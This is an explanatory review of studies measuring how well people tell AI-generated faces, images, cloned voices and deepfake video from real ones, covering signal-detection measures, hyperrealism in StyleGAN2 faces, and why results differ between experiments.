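# Human accuracy at spotting AI-generated faces, images, voices and video

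## How is detection tested, and what did tests with AI-generated faces show?

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that a generative AI model has produced or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person, often a real one, doing or saying something that never happened. Synthetic media are used for entertainment, but also for fraud, propaganda and sexual abuse. Before the 2020 US elections, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress and opened a Twitter account in the candidate's name, with a portrait of a middle-aged man who did not exist. Twitter verified the account. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, start from this case and ask whether an ordinary viewer could have spotted the fake portrait. Researchers have asked the same question about other pictures, voices and video, and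 people often score near 50%, the result expected from guessing.

### The task and the measures

In the standard task, participants see or hear one item at a time and answer "real" or "synthetic". Usually half the items are synthetic. A less common version shows items in pairs. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) showed a photograph and an AI-generated face side by side for 1.5 seconds and asked which was real. Because every pair has exactly one real face, a habit of answering "real" cannot affect the score.

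Most of the synthetic pictures in this research come from two kinds of model. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two neural networks: a generator that turns random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator that learns to distinguish those pictures from photographs. Whenever the discriminator identifies a synthetic picture, training adjusts the generator, until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. StyleGAN2, a GAN from Nvidia, made the faces in the best-known studies. Most newer tools use a diffusion model, which learns to recover photographs step by step after noise has been added to them. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. A GAN produces one category of picture, such as faces or cats, whereas a diffusion model can produce almost anything a user describes, according to the Content Authenticity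 Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024).

Accuracy is the share of all items, real and synthetic, that a participant labels correctly. The detection rate is the share of synthetic items labeled correctly, and it can be misleading because it ignores mistakes on real items. If half the items are synthetic, someone who labels 80% of items synthetic at random will, on average, have a detection rate of 80% but an accuracy of 50%.

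That habit of favouring one answer is response bias. Signal detection theory separates it from sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, define a hit as answering "real" to a real item and a false alarm as answering "real" to a synthetic one. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

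Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The careless participant above answers "real" to 20% of the real items and 20% of the synthetic ones, so the two terms cancel and d′ is zero. A positive d′ means that the person can tell the two kinds of item apart, while a negative d′ means that they answer "real" more often to synthetic items than to real ones. The criterion c measures bias and is minus half the sum of the same two z-scores. A negative c means a lean towards answering "real", which Ivory and colleagues found for both faces and voices.

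### Nightingale and Farid's experiments

Nightingale and Farid used 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), an early abstract of the first experiment, describes how the researchers matched the two sets. A neural network reduced each synthetic face to a short list of numbers and used these numbers to find the most similar faces in Flickr-Faces-HQ, the photographs used to train StyleGAN2. The researchers then picked one of these by hand, avoiding complex backgrounds and other people in the frame.

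They then recruited 315 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read a brief tutorial with examples of both kinds of face, then classified 128 faces with no time limit. Half the faces were real, but participants weren't told this. Average accuracy was 48.2% and d′ was −0.09, both slightly below the level expected from guessing. The abstract also reports no response bias, based on a β of 0.99 (β is another index of bias, on which 1 means none). This is weak evidence, because β is close to 1 whenever d′ is close to zero.

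The test is hard because the matching removes differences in pose, age and setting that might give a face away, and because the researchers discarded synthetic faces with obvious artefacts, the visible flaws that a generator leaves. The 48.2% accuracy therefore applies only to StyleGAN2 faces without obvious flaws. This is arguably the right condition for estimating how well people detect fake profiles, since a fraudster choosing a portrait would also discard flawed ones. The figure is weak evidence of how often people would spot an unselected StyleGAN2 face. A second experiment, which added training and feedback, raised accuracy only to 59%.

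In their third experiment, Nightingale and Farid asked people to rate how trustworthy faces looked, not whether they were real. They thought synthetic faces might seem more or less trustworthy than real ones, and that this gut reaction could help expose them. A new group of 223 people each rated 128 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) reports an average of 4.82 for synthetic faces and 4.48 for real faces, a difference of 7.7%. The difference is reliable but modest, at about a third of a point, while women's faces outscored men's by more than half a point. Smiling does not explain it, because people tend to trust smiling faces more, yet 65.5% of the real faces were smiling compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy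 than real faces*. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that a later experiment found the same order, with averages of 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real faces.

Nightingale and Farid suggested in 2022 that synthetic faces may be trusted more because they look more like the average face. Earlier research had found that people trust average-looking faces more, but the two had not tested this explanation. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, returned to the same 800 faces and added 400 from a diffusion model. To measure averageness, they used software to locate 478 landmark points on each face and computed how far those points lay from the average real face of the same gender and race. The StyleGAN2 faces were closer to the average. But greater averageness went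 with greater trust in only five of the eight gender-and-race groups of StyleGAN2 faces (the trend was steepest for White women) and in two of the eight groups of photographs. Among photographs of East Asian men, it went with less trust. The hypothesis seems to hold only for some faces, so averageness can be at most part of the reason.

### White faces and AI hyperrealism

Average accuracy in Nightingale and Farid's first experiment was 48.2%, close to what guessing would produce. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) split the data by the race of the face and found that participants were guessing only on the non-White faces. They judged White synthetic faces human 69.5% of the time and White real faces human 52.2% of the time. For non-White faces the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, a difference well within chance. Miller and colleagues call the White result AI hyperrealism,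 meaning that people judge the AI-generated faces human more often than they do photographs of real people.

The 48% overall accuracy can be calculated from the published percentages for the two patterns. Participants took 69.5% of White synthetic faces for human, so they caught the other 30.5%, and they were right about 52.2% of White real faces. With equal numbers of synthetic and real faces, accuracy was (30.5 + 52.2) / 2, or about 41%, for White faces and (49.5 + 51.3) / 2, or about 50%, for non-White faces. White faces made up a quarter of the pool, so overall accuracy was a quarter of 41.35 plus three quarters of 50.4, or 48.1%, which agrees with the published 48.2% to within rounding.

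The same percentages give a sensitivity that is clearly negative for White faces. The hit rate is 52.2% and the false-alarm rate 69.5%, so d′ = 0.055 − 0.510 = −0.455. Miller and colleagues report −0.59 because they computed d′ for each participant and then averaged the results. z stretches percentages near 0 and 100, so participants with hit or false-alarm rates near those extremes count for more in that average.

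People who perceive no difference between real and synthetic faces will score near 50% over many trials. The 315 participants reliably scored below that on White faces, at 41%, so they must have responded to a difference between the two kinds of face but misinterpreted it. If they had reversed every answer, they would have scored 59%. Response bias alone cannot explain this. Participants did lean towards "human" for White faces, giving that answer about 61% of the time overall, but a general lean would raise the rate for both real and synthetic faces, and participants answered "human" 17 percentage points more often for synthetic faces than for real ones.

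Screening for artefacts could have created the effect, because discarding flawed synthetic faces removes the ones that people would have caught, which must lower accuracy. Miller and colleagues reply that they screened faces of every race by the same rules, and only White faces came out hyperreal. This addresses why White faces differ from the rest, but not how large the effect would be with an unscreened set.

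Miller and colleagues then ran the test again with new participants and only the White faces, 100 synthetic and 100 real. Each of the 124 participants judged 100 faces, either the men's or the women's. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human, with an average d′ of −0.49. Four of the five faces most often judged human were synthetic, and 93% of those who saw the top one thought it was human. Four of the five faces most often judged to be AI were photographs of real people, including one that 90% of viewers judged to be AI. Chow and colleagues point out that individual values of d′ varied widely, from about −2 to about 2. The best participant reached 80% accuracy. The people who misjudged the most AI faces tended to be the most confident.

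All 124 participants were White US residents aged 18 to 50. The researchers restricted the sample because people often perceive faces of their own race differently from others, so the replication did not test whether other groups see White AI faces the same way. There is some evidence in the original data that they do. About 73% of Nightingale and Farid's participants were White, and the reanalysis found no significant difference between White and non-White participants in how they judged White faces.

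### Why the synthetic faces look more human

Miller and colleagues used face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991, to explain the effect. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, each representing one way faces vary. Typical faces cluster around the average face at the centre, and distinctive faces lie further out, with few others nearby. Faces near the centre are easy to confuse with others and hard to remember, and tend to look familiar and attractive.

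An image generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs best, and may exaggerate them. StyleGAN2 learned mostly from White faces. In their supplemental materials, Miller and colleagues report classifying 1,046 randomly chosen photographs from its training collection by eye and counting about 69% as White. They therefore predicted that its White faces would cluster near the centre of face-space and look especially plausible. Ivory and Nightingale describe another mechanism with a similar effect. GAN operators often use a "truncation trick", which restricts the generator's random inputs to values near the middle of their range. This makes the pictures cleaner and less varied, and moves the faces towards the average.

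This explanation of the GAN's behavior is plausible, but the link to race remains an inference. A direct test would compare a GAN trained on equal numbers of faces from each race with GANs each trained on a single race. Miller and colleagues leave that test to future work.

The researchers tested which visible qualities mislead people. They recruited 610 new raters and told them nothing about AI. Each rater scored faces on a single attribute from 0 to 100, and every face received at least 20 ratings on each of 14 attributes. Four of the attributes came from face-space theory, nine came from what participants in the replication said they had looked at, and the last was perceived age.

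The analysis uses a lens model, a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It measures how strongly each attribute differs between AI and real faces (cue validity) and how strongly the attribute sways people's judgements (cue utilisation). Multiplying the two gives the attribute's contribution to right or wrong answers. For example, AI faces looked much better proportioned than real ones (a standardised link of −0.81 from being a real face to looking proportional), and people tended to judge well-proportioned faces human (0.58). The product is −0.47, by far the largest contribution of any attribute. It is negative because the cue pushed people towards the wrong answer.

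Nine attributes separated the two kinds of face. The table shows the mean ratings from Miller and colleagues and how people used each attribute.

| Attribute | AI faces | Real faces | Use in judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 71.1 | 50.2 | Wrong way: people took good proportions as human |
| Familiar | 31.4 | 21.9 | Wrong way: people took familiarity as human |
| Memorable | 44.0 | 55.2 | Wrong way: people took forgettable faces as human |
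| Attractive | 56.5 | 41.6 | Right way |
| Symmetrical | 66.7 | 51.4 | Right way |
| Consistent lighting | 62.8 | 47.2 | Right way |
| Distinctive | 39.9 | 52.6 | No reliable use |
| Image quality | 72.8 | 62.0 | No reliable use |
| Expressive | 48.3 | 56.1 | No reliable use |

People correctly suspected faces that were very attractive or very symmetrical, and these cues together with lighting contributed +0.37. Proportion, familiarity and memorability outweighed them, contributing −0.67. A direct effect of −0.22 remained, so something outside the 14 attributes also made AI faces look human. Miller and colleagues describe the attributes as explaining most of hyperrealism, but by their coefficients the net share is nearer half, since the total effect was −0.41.

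Of the ratings in the table, distinctiveness is the closest to averageness itself. It clearly separated AI from real faces, but people did not reliably use it. Similarly, when Ivory and Nightingale measured facial landmarks, accuracy did not change significantly as faces became more average in any of their 24 combinations of face source, gender and race. So if face-space theory explains hyperrealism, it probably does so through impressions that accompany averageness, such as familiarity and good proportions, and geometric averageness has little effect by itself.

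Miller and colleagues also tested whether the ratings contained enough information to tell AI faces from photographs. They gave all 14 ratings to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, and repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the faces and tested it on the remaining tenth. It correctly classified 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 photographs, or 94% overall. The program used only people's ratings of the faces, not the pictures themselves, so the information participants needed was visible to people.

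A careful viewer should not be expected to match the program's score of 94%. The program used the averaged impressions of 20 or more raters per attribute, and it learned from labelled examples whether each cue suggested a real or a synthetic face. A participant has only one noisy impression and, in this experiment, got no feedback. The cues may also become less useful as image generators change. All of Miller and colleagues' synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, and Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism in a similar test with faces from a diffusion model.

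## Does accuracy fall as image generators improve?

StyleGAN2 is now an old generator, and people might do even worse with images from newer ones. The most direct evidence of a decline comes from *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das at the research group Epoch AI. It reports that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a text-to-image tool, about 71% of the time. They identify images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

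Both percentages appear to be the share of AI-generated images that people correctly identified, so 54% doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing. If they mistook only 20% of photographs for AI-generated images, their accuracy on an equal mix of the two would be 67%. The 17-point gap between old and new models is more informative than the 54%. If people judged images from both in one test, a general habit of answering "real" would lower both rates, and the gap would have to come from the images.

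The survey company Conjointly has tested US adults three times and found a smaller fall. *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* (Lee, 2025) reports that respondents correctly identified 56% of AI images in June 2023, 48% in October 2024 and 52% in September 2025. Scores on photographs also fell, from 57% to 51% and then 49%. Better generators don't change photographs, so the drop in those scores must come from a different choice of photographs or from warier viewers.

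The AI images also changed between surveys. Conjointly's *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* (2024) describes seven images from the generator FLUX.1, whereas the 2025 survey used six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 2025, 74% of the 301 respondents spotted a fake view of an Italian lakeside town, but only 35% spotted a fake canal crew in Venice. Without the lakeside picture, the 2025 average would have been 47.6%, almost the same as in 2024, so that one picture accounts for the whole apparent recovery.

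### Landscapes, buildings and other pictures

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab ran a much larger test as an online quiz. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that some 12,500 people made in early August 2024. Each game showed 15 images picked at random from 350 photographs, around 700 diffusion images and some GAN faces. The researchers included both easy and hard AI images to show people the average output of these tools.

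Players were right 62% of the time overall. Answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, because about two thirds of the images they saw were synthetic. Players still had some ability to tell AI images from photographs, though not much. They got 63% of the AI images right and, based on the published counts, about 59% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of a little under 0.6.

Participants did best on pictures of people, at 65% according to TechSpot, and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Roca and colleagues suggest that people notice when something is wrong with a face because they are so practised at looking at faces. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) summarises two other experiments that found opposite patterns. Lu and colleagues (2023) found about 65% accuracy for images of people and 56.5% for landscapes, while Cooke and colleagues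 (2024) found 46.6% for faces and 54.4% for landscapes. Whether an image has a visible flaw seems to matter more than its subject.

The Microsoft results by generator do not show accuracy falling steadily as the technology improves. Players scored below 50% on only two kinds of synthetic image, GAN faces, which were the oldest technology in the quiz, and inpainted images, in which a generator replaces one part of a photograph. To make the inpainted images, software selected an object, a second model described it, and Stable Diffusion XL painted a new version from the description. Most of the picture is still a photograph, so there is little synthetic content for a viewer to notice. Roca and colleagues warn against ranking the generators by these scores because the quiz did not use comparable images from each.

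Style may explain some of the pattern. Roca and colleagues think the public has learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of popular tools such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3. GAN faces look more like amateur snapshots because the GANs learned from such pictures. Relying on that polished look would also make people mistake some photographs for AI images, and the three images that players got wrong most often were all photographs. The worst was a picture of US troops in Afghanistan in which a fast shutter had frozen the helicopter's blades. Only 12.6% of players judged it to be real. If Roca and colleagues are right, some of Epoch AI's 71% for early Midjourney may be due to its recognisable style, and images from a newer model could escape detection simply by looking more ordinary.

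In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors, all without people. Five of the AI images came from each of five generators. Participants detected 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, which implies an average of about 72% for the other four generators.

FLUX.1-dev also came first of the five in the GenAI Arena, a public ranking of image generators that Högemann and colleagues used to choose the five. This supports the idea that better generators are harder to detect, and the evidence is fairly good in one respect, because the same people judged all five. However, the 29% is based on five pictures that the researchers themselves chose, and difficulty varied a great deal from picture to picture.

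Other studies of mixed pictures have produced very different averages. Guarnera, Zangara and colleagues report accuracy between 47% and 55% on recent AI images. Kamali and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50,000 participants on pictures of people from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*, they correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. Simple portraits were harder to judge than group photos, which give a generator more chances to make a visible mistake.

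### Faces from newer generators

A newer generator can also produce faces that are easier to spot. Alexis McGuire and colleagues tested 169 people on 96 faces, including photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. Lancaster University reports that participants averaged 58.4% accuracy, ten percentage points above Nightingale and Farid's result with StyleGAN2 faces alone. Participants rated the diffusion faces as less realistic than the GAN faces. Ivory and colleagues found about 65% accuracy with diffusion faces. One likely reason diffusion faces are easier to spot is that face GANs specialise in faces.

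People nevertheless trusted the diffusion faces most. In McGuire and colleagues' follow-up experiment, participants rated the trustworthiness of diffusion faces at 4.70 out of 7 on average, about a third of a point above GAN faces, which they in turn trusted more than photographs. McGuire suggests that people judge realism and trustworthiness through different psychological mechanisms. A diffusion portrait might therefore be less convincing than a GAN portrait when viewers are looking for fakes, but more convincing when they are not.

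Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found much higher accuracy with even newer tools. They selected 70 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the dataset StyleGAN2 was trained on, and in July 2025 used ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to generate one counterpart each for every photograph. From August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits online. Average accuracy was 85.2%, and half the participants scored 90% or more. ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder to classify than Imagen 3's.

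A follow-up, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 vision-language models on the same portraits and compared their accuracy with that of people of different ages. These models are AI systems that take both images and text as input. Average human accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their 20s to 65.9% for those in their 60s. The best models available in June 2026 reached about 87%, level with young adults, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also mislabeled 22.7% of the photographs as AI-generated, so its overall accuracy was 88.6%. The human participants showed almost no such bias, correctly identifying 85.7% of photographs and 84.7% of AI portraits.

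Kramer, Jones and colleagues got nearly the opposite result, also with ChatGPT, in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025). They gave it 96 of the photographs that Nightingale and Farid had used and, for each one, asked for a fictional person with the same pose, lighting and background. Their 110 participants averaged 43% accuracy. A statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between faces estimated accuracy at 41%, with 62% for photographs and only 20% for synthetic images. The average d′ was −0.50, about as low as in the hyperrealism experiment with White StyleGAN2 faces.

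### Why the results range from 41% to 85%

The two ChatGPT experiments make a useful comparison because both showed one portrait at a time, took their photographs from the same collection, and used those photographs to guide generation of the synthetic faces.

| | Kim and Kim | Kramer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | ChatGPT-4o's own image generation; Imagen 3 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) with DALL·E |
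| Participants | 1,664, aged 20–69, about 80% on phones | 110, average age 41, no phones |
| Portraits per person | 20, after 4 practice trials with feedback | 96, plus 4 obvious fakes; no feedback |
| Photographs correct | 85.7% | 62% |
| Synthetic images correct | 84.7% | 20% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that their participants scored high because the task was narrow and clean, and because people may be learning what AI images look like. The task cannot explain the difference from Kramer and colleagues' result, since their task was just as narrow. Learning probably doesn't explain it either, because both teams used the same version of ChatGPT and their experiments cannot have been many years apart.

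Kim and colleagues also argue that their portraits were not trivially easy, because the 19 models' scores ranged from 58.3% to 92.8%. That range is weak evidence of how hard the portraits were for people. The lowest-scoring model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, labelled nearly everything real, including about nine in ten of the ChatGPT portraits, and a model can do that even when the fakes are obvious to people.

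Differences in participants' age and device do not explain the gap. Even people in their 60s scored about 66% in Kim and Kim's experiment, far above the average in Kramer and colleagues' study. People on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones, so excluding phones should have raised scores in Kramer and colleagues' study. Their participants were not clicking at random either, since the photographs they found hard were largely the ones that Nightingale and Farid's participants had found hard (a correlation of 0.66). Volunteers for a public web test may be unusually interested in AI, but the players of Microsoft's quiz presumably were too, and they averaged 62%.

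**Response bias.** Kramer and colleagues' participants answered "real photo" for about 62% of photographs and 80% of synthetic images. This bias towards "real photo" explains why they did so much better on photographs, but not why their overall score was low. An unbiased person with the same d′ of −0.50 would get about 40% of each kind right. The bias may have come partly from the instructions, which told participants to expect a few obviously computer-generated images as attention checks. People who expect fakes to be obvious could easily mistake subtle ones for photographs.

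**Generator and prompt.** Including Imagen 3 portraits made Kim and Kim's test easier, but not by enough to explain the gap between the two experiments. Each participant saw equal numbers of ChatGPT and Imagen portraits and caught 84.7% of the two combined. Even if participants caught every Imagen portrait, they must have caught at least 69% of the ChatGPT ones, compared with 20% in Kramer and colleagues' experiment. However, the two experiments used different image generators under the name "ChatGPT". Kramer and colleagues describe the chatbot as passing a description to DALL·E, a separate diffusion model, while Kim and Kim used the image generation built into ChatGPT-4o. The prompts also differed, and either difference could have changed how every face looked.

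**Selection and editing.** Choosing convincing images can lower accuracy, and probably explains part of the difference between Nightingale and Farid's 48%, from faces without obvious flaws, and Microsoft's 62%, from a mixture. Selection is a less obvious explanation here, because both teams made a counterpart for each photograph rather than collecting the best fakes. But Kramer and colleagues then edited their synthetic images by hand, adjusting colour temperature, saturation, brightness, contrast and blur to match each portrait to its photograph, because ChatGPT's portraits were uniformly high quality while the photographs varied.

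This editing seems the most promising explanation. Kim and Kim's participants most often said they relied on a painting-like appearance, texture or intuition, and phone users who mentioned texture scored 4 points higher than otherwise similar people who did not. Changes to blur, contrast and colour could hide those visual cues. The practice trials may also have helped, since they showed participants a labelled example from each generator, but Nightingale and Farid's training and feedback raised accuracy by only about 11 points. Researchers could test the effect of editing by randomly assigning people to see edited or unedited versions of the same portraits.

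Edited portraits are a fair test because a fraudster can blur an image or mute its colours in seconds. The 41% may therefore be a better guide to deliberate deception, and the 85% to portraits that someone posts straight from the tool.

### What pooled studies can show about a trend

The meta-analysis *As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, which reduces the influence of any one set of images. It found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1%.

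| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |

Every interval includes 50%, which is why Diel and colleagues describe performance as at chance. But the intervals are wide enough to also be consistent with moderate ability and, for audio, with very good performance. The ranking of the media types is no more certain than the averages.

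Diel and colleagues also pooled odds ratios and obtained 0.64, which they translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 divided by 1.64). This is lower than the 55.5% accuracy, but the two figures are compatible if people usually tend to answer "real", as Kramer and colleagues' participants did. For example, in a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, a person who caught 39% of the fakes and accepted 72% of the real items would score 55.5%.

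Frank and colleagues (2024) tested 3,002 people in three countries on images, audio and text in the same way, which can avoid some of the differences between separate experiments. Högemann and colleagues report that accuracy on images was slightly below 50%, and Kim and Kim describe all three kinds of synthetic media as often nearly indistinguishable from human-made material. The low scores are therefore not limited to one country, but one round of testing cannot show whether people used to do better.

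Pooling older and newer studies cannot easily show a decline in accuracy either. Diel and colleagues included only studies of high-quality deepfakes, so their average reflects older generators' most convincing output, which could hide a real decline. Their search also ended in October 2024, before the newest models in Epoch AI's comparison were released. They also had only 18 image results. If the reported intervals are the usual 95% ones, and the results were split into nine older and nine newer ones, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 11 to 12 points. A true fall of 17 points, the size of Epoch AI's gap, would often be indistinguishable from noise.

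More studies would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove the confounding. Accuracy in the two ChatGPT experiments differs by more than 40 points, and in a meta-analysis that sorted studies by date, such a difference in method could look like a rise or fall in accuracy over time. Pooling could reveal a trend if many studies used the same images and procedures, or at least recorded them well enough for analysts to compare similar studies.

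Comparisons within one experiment are more informative for now, but they disagree. In Högemann and colleagues' experiment, images from the top-ranked generator were by far the hardest to detect, while in McGuire and colleagues' experiment, the newer generator made the less realistic faces. Epoch AI's figures suggest that accuracy fell substantially between early Midjourney and recent models, but they don't show that each new generator is harder to detect than the last. Any such comparison also has to account for changes in the viewers, who may get better at spotting fakes while the fakes improve. Researchers could measure these two changes separately by showing the same old images to new participants every year, alongside unselected images that the latest tools made from the same prompts.

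## How well do people detect cloned voices and synthetic video?

People may have more chances to notice a mistake in synthetic speech and video than in a still image, because the generator also has to reproduce rhythm, breathing or movement. Diel and colleagues' pooled averages suggest this but are too imprecise to be conclusive. Individual experiments are more informative, though they tested very different kinds of synthetic voice and video.

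### Generic voices and voice clones

Text-to-speech software turns written words into spoken audio. It can generate a generic synthetic voice that fits a description, such as a young British woman, but isn't any real person's voice. It can also produce a voice clone, which imitates a particular person and requires recordings of them.

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested VITS, an older text-to-speech method, with one version trained on a woman reading English and another on a woman reading Mandarin. About half of the 529 listeners heard 20 clips one at a time and correctly identified 73% of the synthetic clips and 68% of the real ones, an overall accuracy of 70% and a d′ of about 1.1. English and Mandarin listeners did about equally well, and replaying the clips didn't help.

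The other listeners heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence and picked out the synthetic one 86% of the time. Comparing two clips is easier than judging one, but for a d′ of 1.1, signal detection theory predicts that this alone would raise accuracy to only about 78%. The rest of the improvement probably came from hearing the same woman say the same words twice, which makes small differences in timing and tone easier to notice. Someone who gets a suspicious phone call rarely has a matching real recording to compare. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that VITS was already dated in 2023, so their 70% is a baseline for older synthesis.

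Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used newer tools from ElevenLabs, which sells voice-generation software. They cloned the voices of 40 real speakers, using about four minutes of recordings for each, and made 40 generic voices that matched the speakers in gender and accent. Three groups of 50 listeners in the UK judged different mixtures of the real, cloned and generic voices.

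| Voices in the test | Real voices judged human | Synthetic voices judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | 41% |
| Real and clones | 62% | 58% |
| All three kinds | 72% | 39% of generic voices, 70% of clones |

Listeners could usually pick out the generic voices, with about 70% accuracy and a d′ of 1.30 in the first group. With clones they were close to guessing, at about 52% accuracy and a d′ of 0.10. The third group's d′ for clones was 0.13, reliably above zero but tiny. (Lavan and colleagues also give that group a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices, which looks like an error, since 72% and 39% correspond to about 0.9.)

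All three groups heard the same 40 real recordings, but listeners judged them human 81% of the time alongside generic voices and only 62% of the time alongside clones. Convincing fakes evidently make people doubt real recordings too. Synthetic faces may likewise have contributed to doubt in Miller and colleagues' study, where participants judged only about half of the real faces human.

No group judged synthetic voices human more often than real ones, so hyperrealism did not appear for voices on average. Some individual clones sounded more real than the speakers they copied, but Lavan and colleagues had only one short sentence per voice and did not formally test these differences. Ivory and colleagues' 54% accuracy for voices also suggests that listeners were close to guessing rather than making a consistent mistake. However, *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* reports hyperrealism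 for AI voices reading mindfulness exercises, and suggests that a calm synthetic voice may suit the material.

Listeners rated the generic voices as less realistic than the human ones but slightly more trustworthy (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100). McGuire and colleagues found the same pattern with faces made by diffusion models.

### Is the voice synthetic, and whose voice is it?

In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters received an automated call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A listener could correctly judge that the voice sounded like Biden's without noticing that software had produced it. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) start from this case in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* and test the two judgements separately. They recorded 220 speakers and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, the service behind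 the Biden call.

For the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The instructions did not mention AI. The median listener answered "same person" for:

- 100% of pairs in which both clips were real and came from one speaker
- 83% of pairs that matched a real speaker with their own clone
- 11% of pairs of real speakers with similar voices

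The median listener matched a real speaker with somebody else's clone only 3.6% of the time, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything, and the clones preserved what was distinctive about each speaker.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly judged 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, for an accuracy of 64% and a d′ of about 0.7. People had some ability to hear that a clone was synthetic, but clones usually passed the identity test when nobody had raised the possibility of AI.

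The 83% doesn't measure how often a clone would fool a relative, because the listeners compared strangers' voices, mostly in clips of a few seconds. Lavan and colleagues point out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. But a person answering an urgent call may pay less attention to the voice than a paid listener does.

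Both teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, yet accuracy was 64% in one experiment and 52% in the other. Differences between the recordings probably explain much of this gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real or synthetic, and used only sentences read aloud. Barrington and colleagues left these sounds in and included spontaneous answers to questions. All of their listeners correctly classified the same six clips, which were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Cleaning up the material seems to remove the cues people rely on, as with Kramer and colleagues' edited portraits.

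Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but the follow-up used only 25 clips. The unscripted ones also tended to be longer, so it is unclear whether length or spontaneity helps more.

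Barrington and colleagues also cite two other tests of older synthetic voices, in which accuracy was 73% and 80%. Together with Mai and colleagues' 70%, these results suggest that people do worse with current clones. The size of the decline is uncertain because the tests used different speakers, clips and listeners.

### Face-swapped video

A face swap replaces the face in a real video and leaves the body, the background and often the sound unchanged. Lip-syncing changes even less, redrawing only the mouth to match new audio. Most of the footage is real in both cases, and any flaws are in or around the face. A text-to-video model generates every frame from a written description. An image-to-video model starts from a still picture, which may be a real photograph, and generates what happens next. Mistakes in these videos can occur anywhere in the scene, such as an object that changes shape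 as it moves, but there is no join between a real body and a fake face for viewers to notice.

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues tested 15,016 people online, mainly on face swaps, and compared them with the leading detection model. In one task, 882 people saw a real video and a deepfake side by side. The technology site Input reports that 82% of them outperformed the model, and that neither practice nor extra time improved their scores.

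In the other task, participants watched one video at a time and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. A person who was 80% sure scored 0.8 if right and 0.2 if wrong. Over 9,000 website visitors and 304 recruited participants averaged between 66% and 72%, depending on the group, according to the magazine Nautilus. Only 13% to 37% of people beat the model in this task. Having the original next to the fake evidently made a large difference, as it did with the voices in Mai and colleagues' study.

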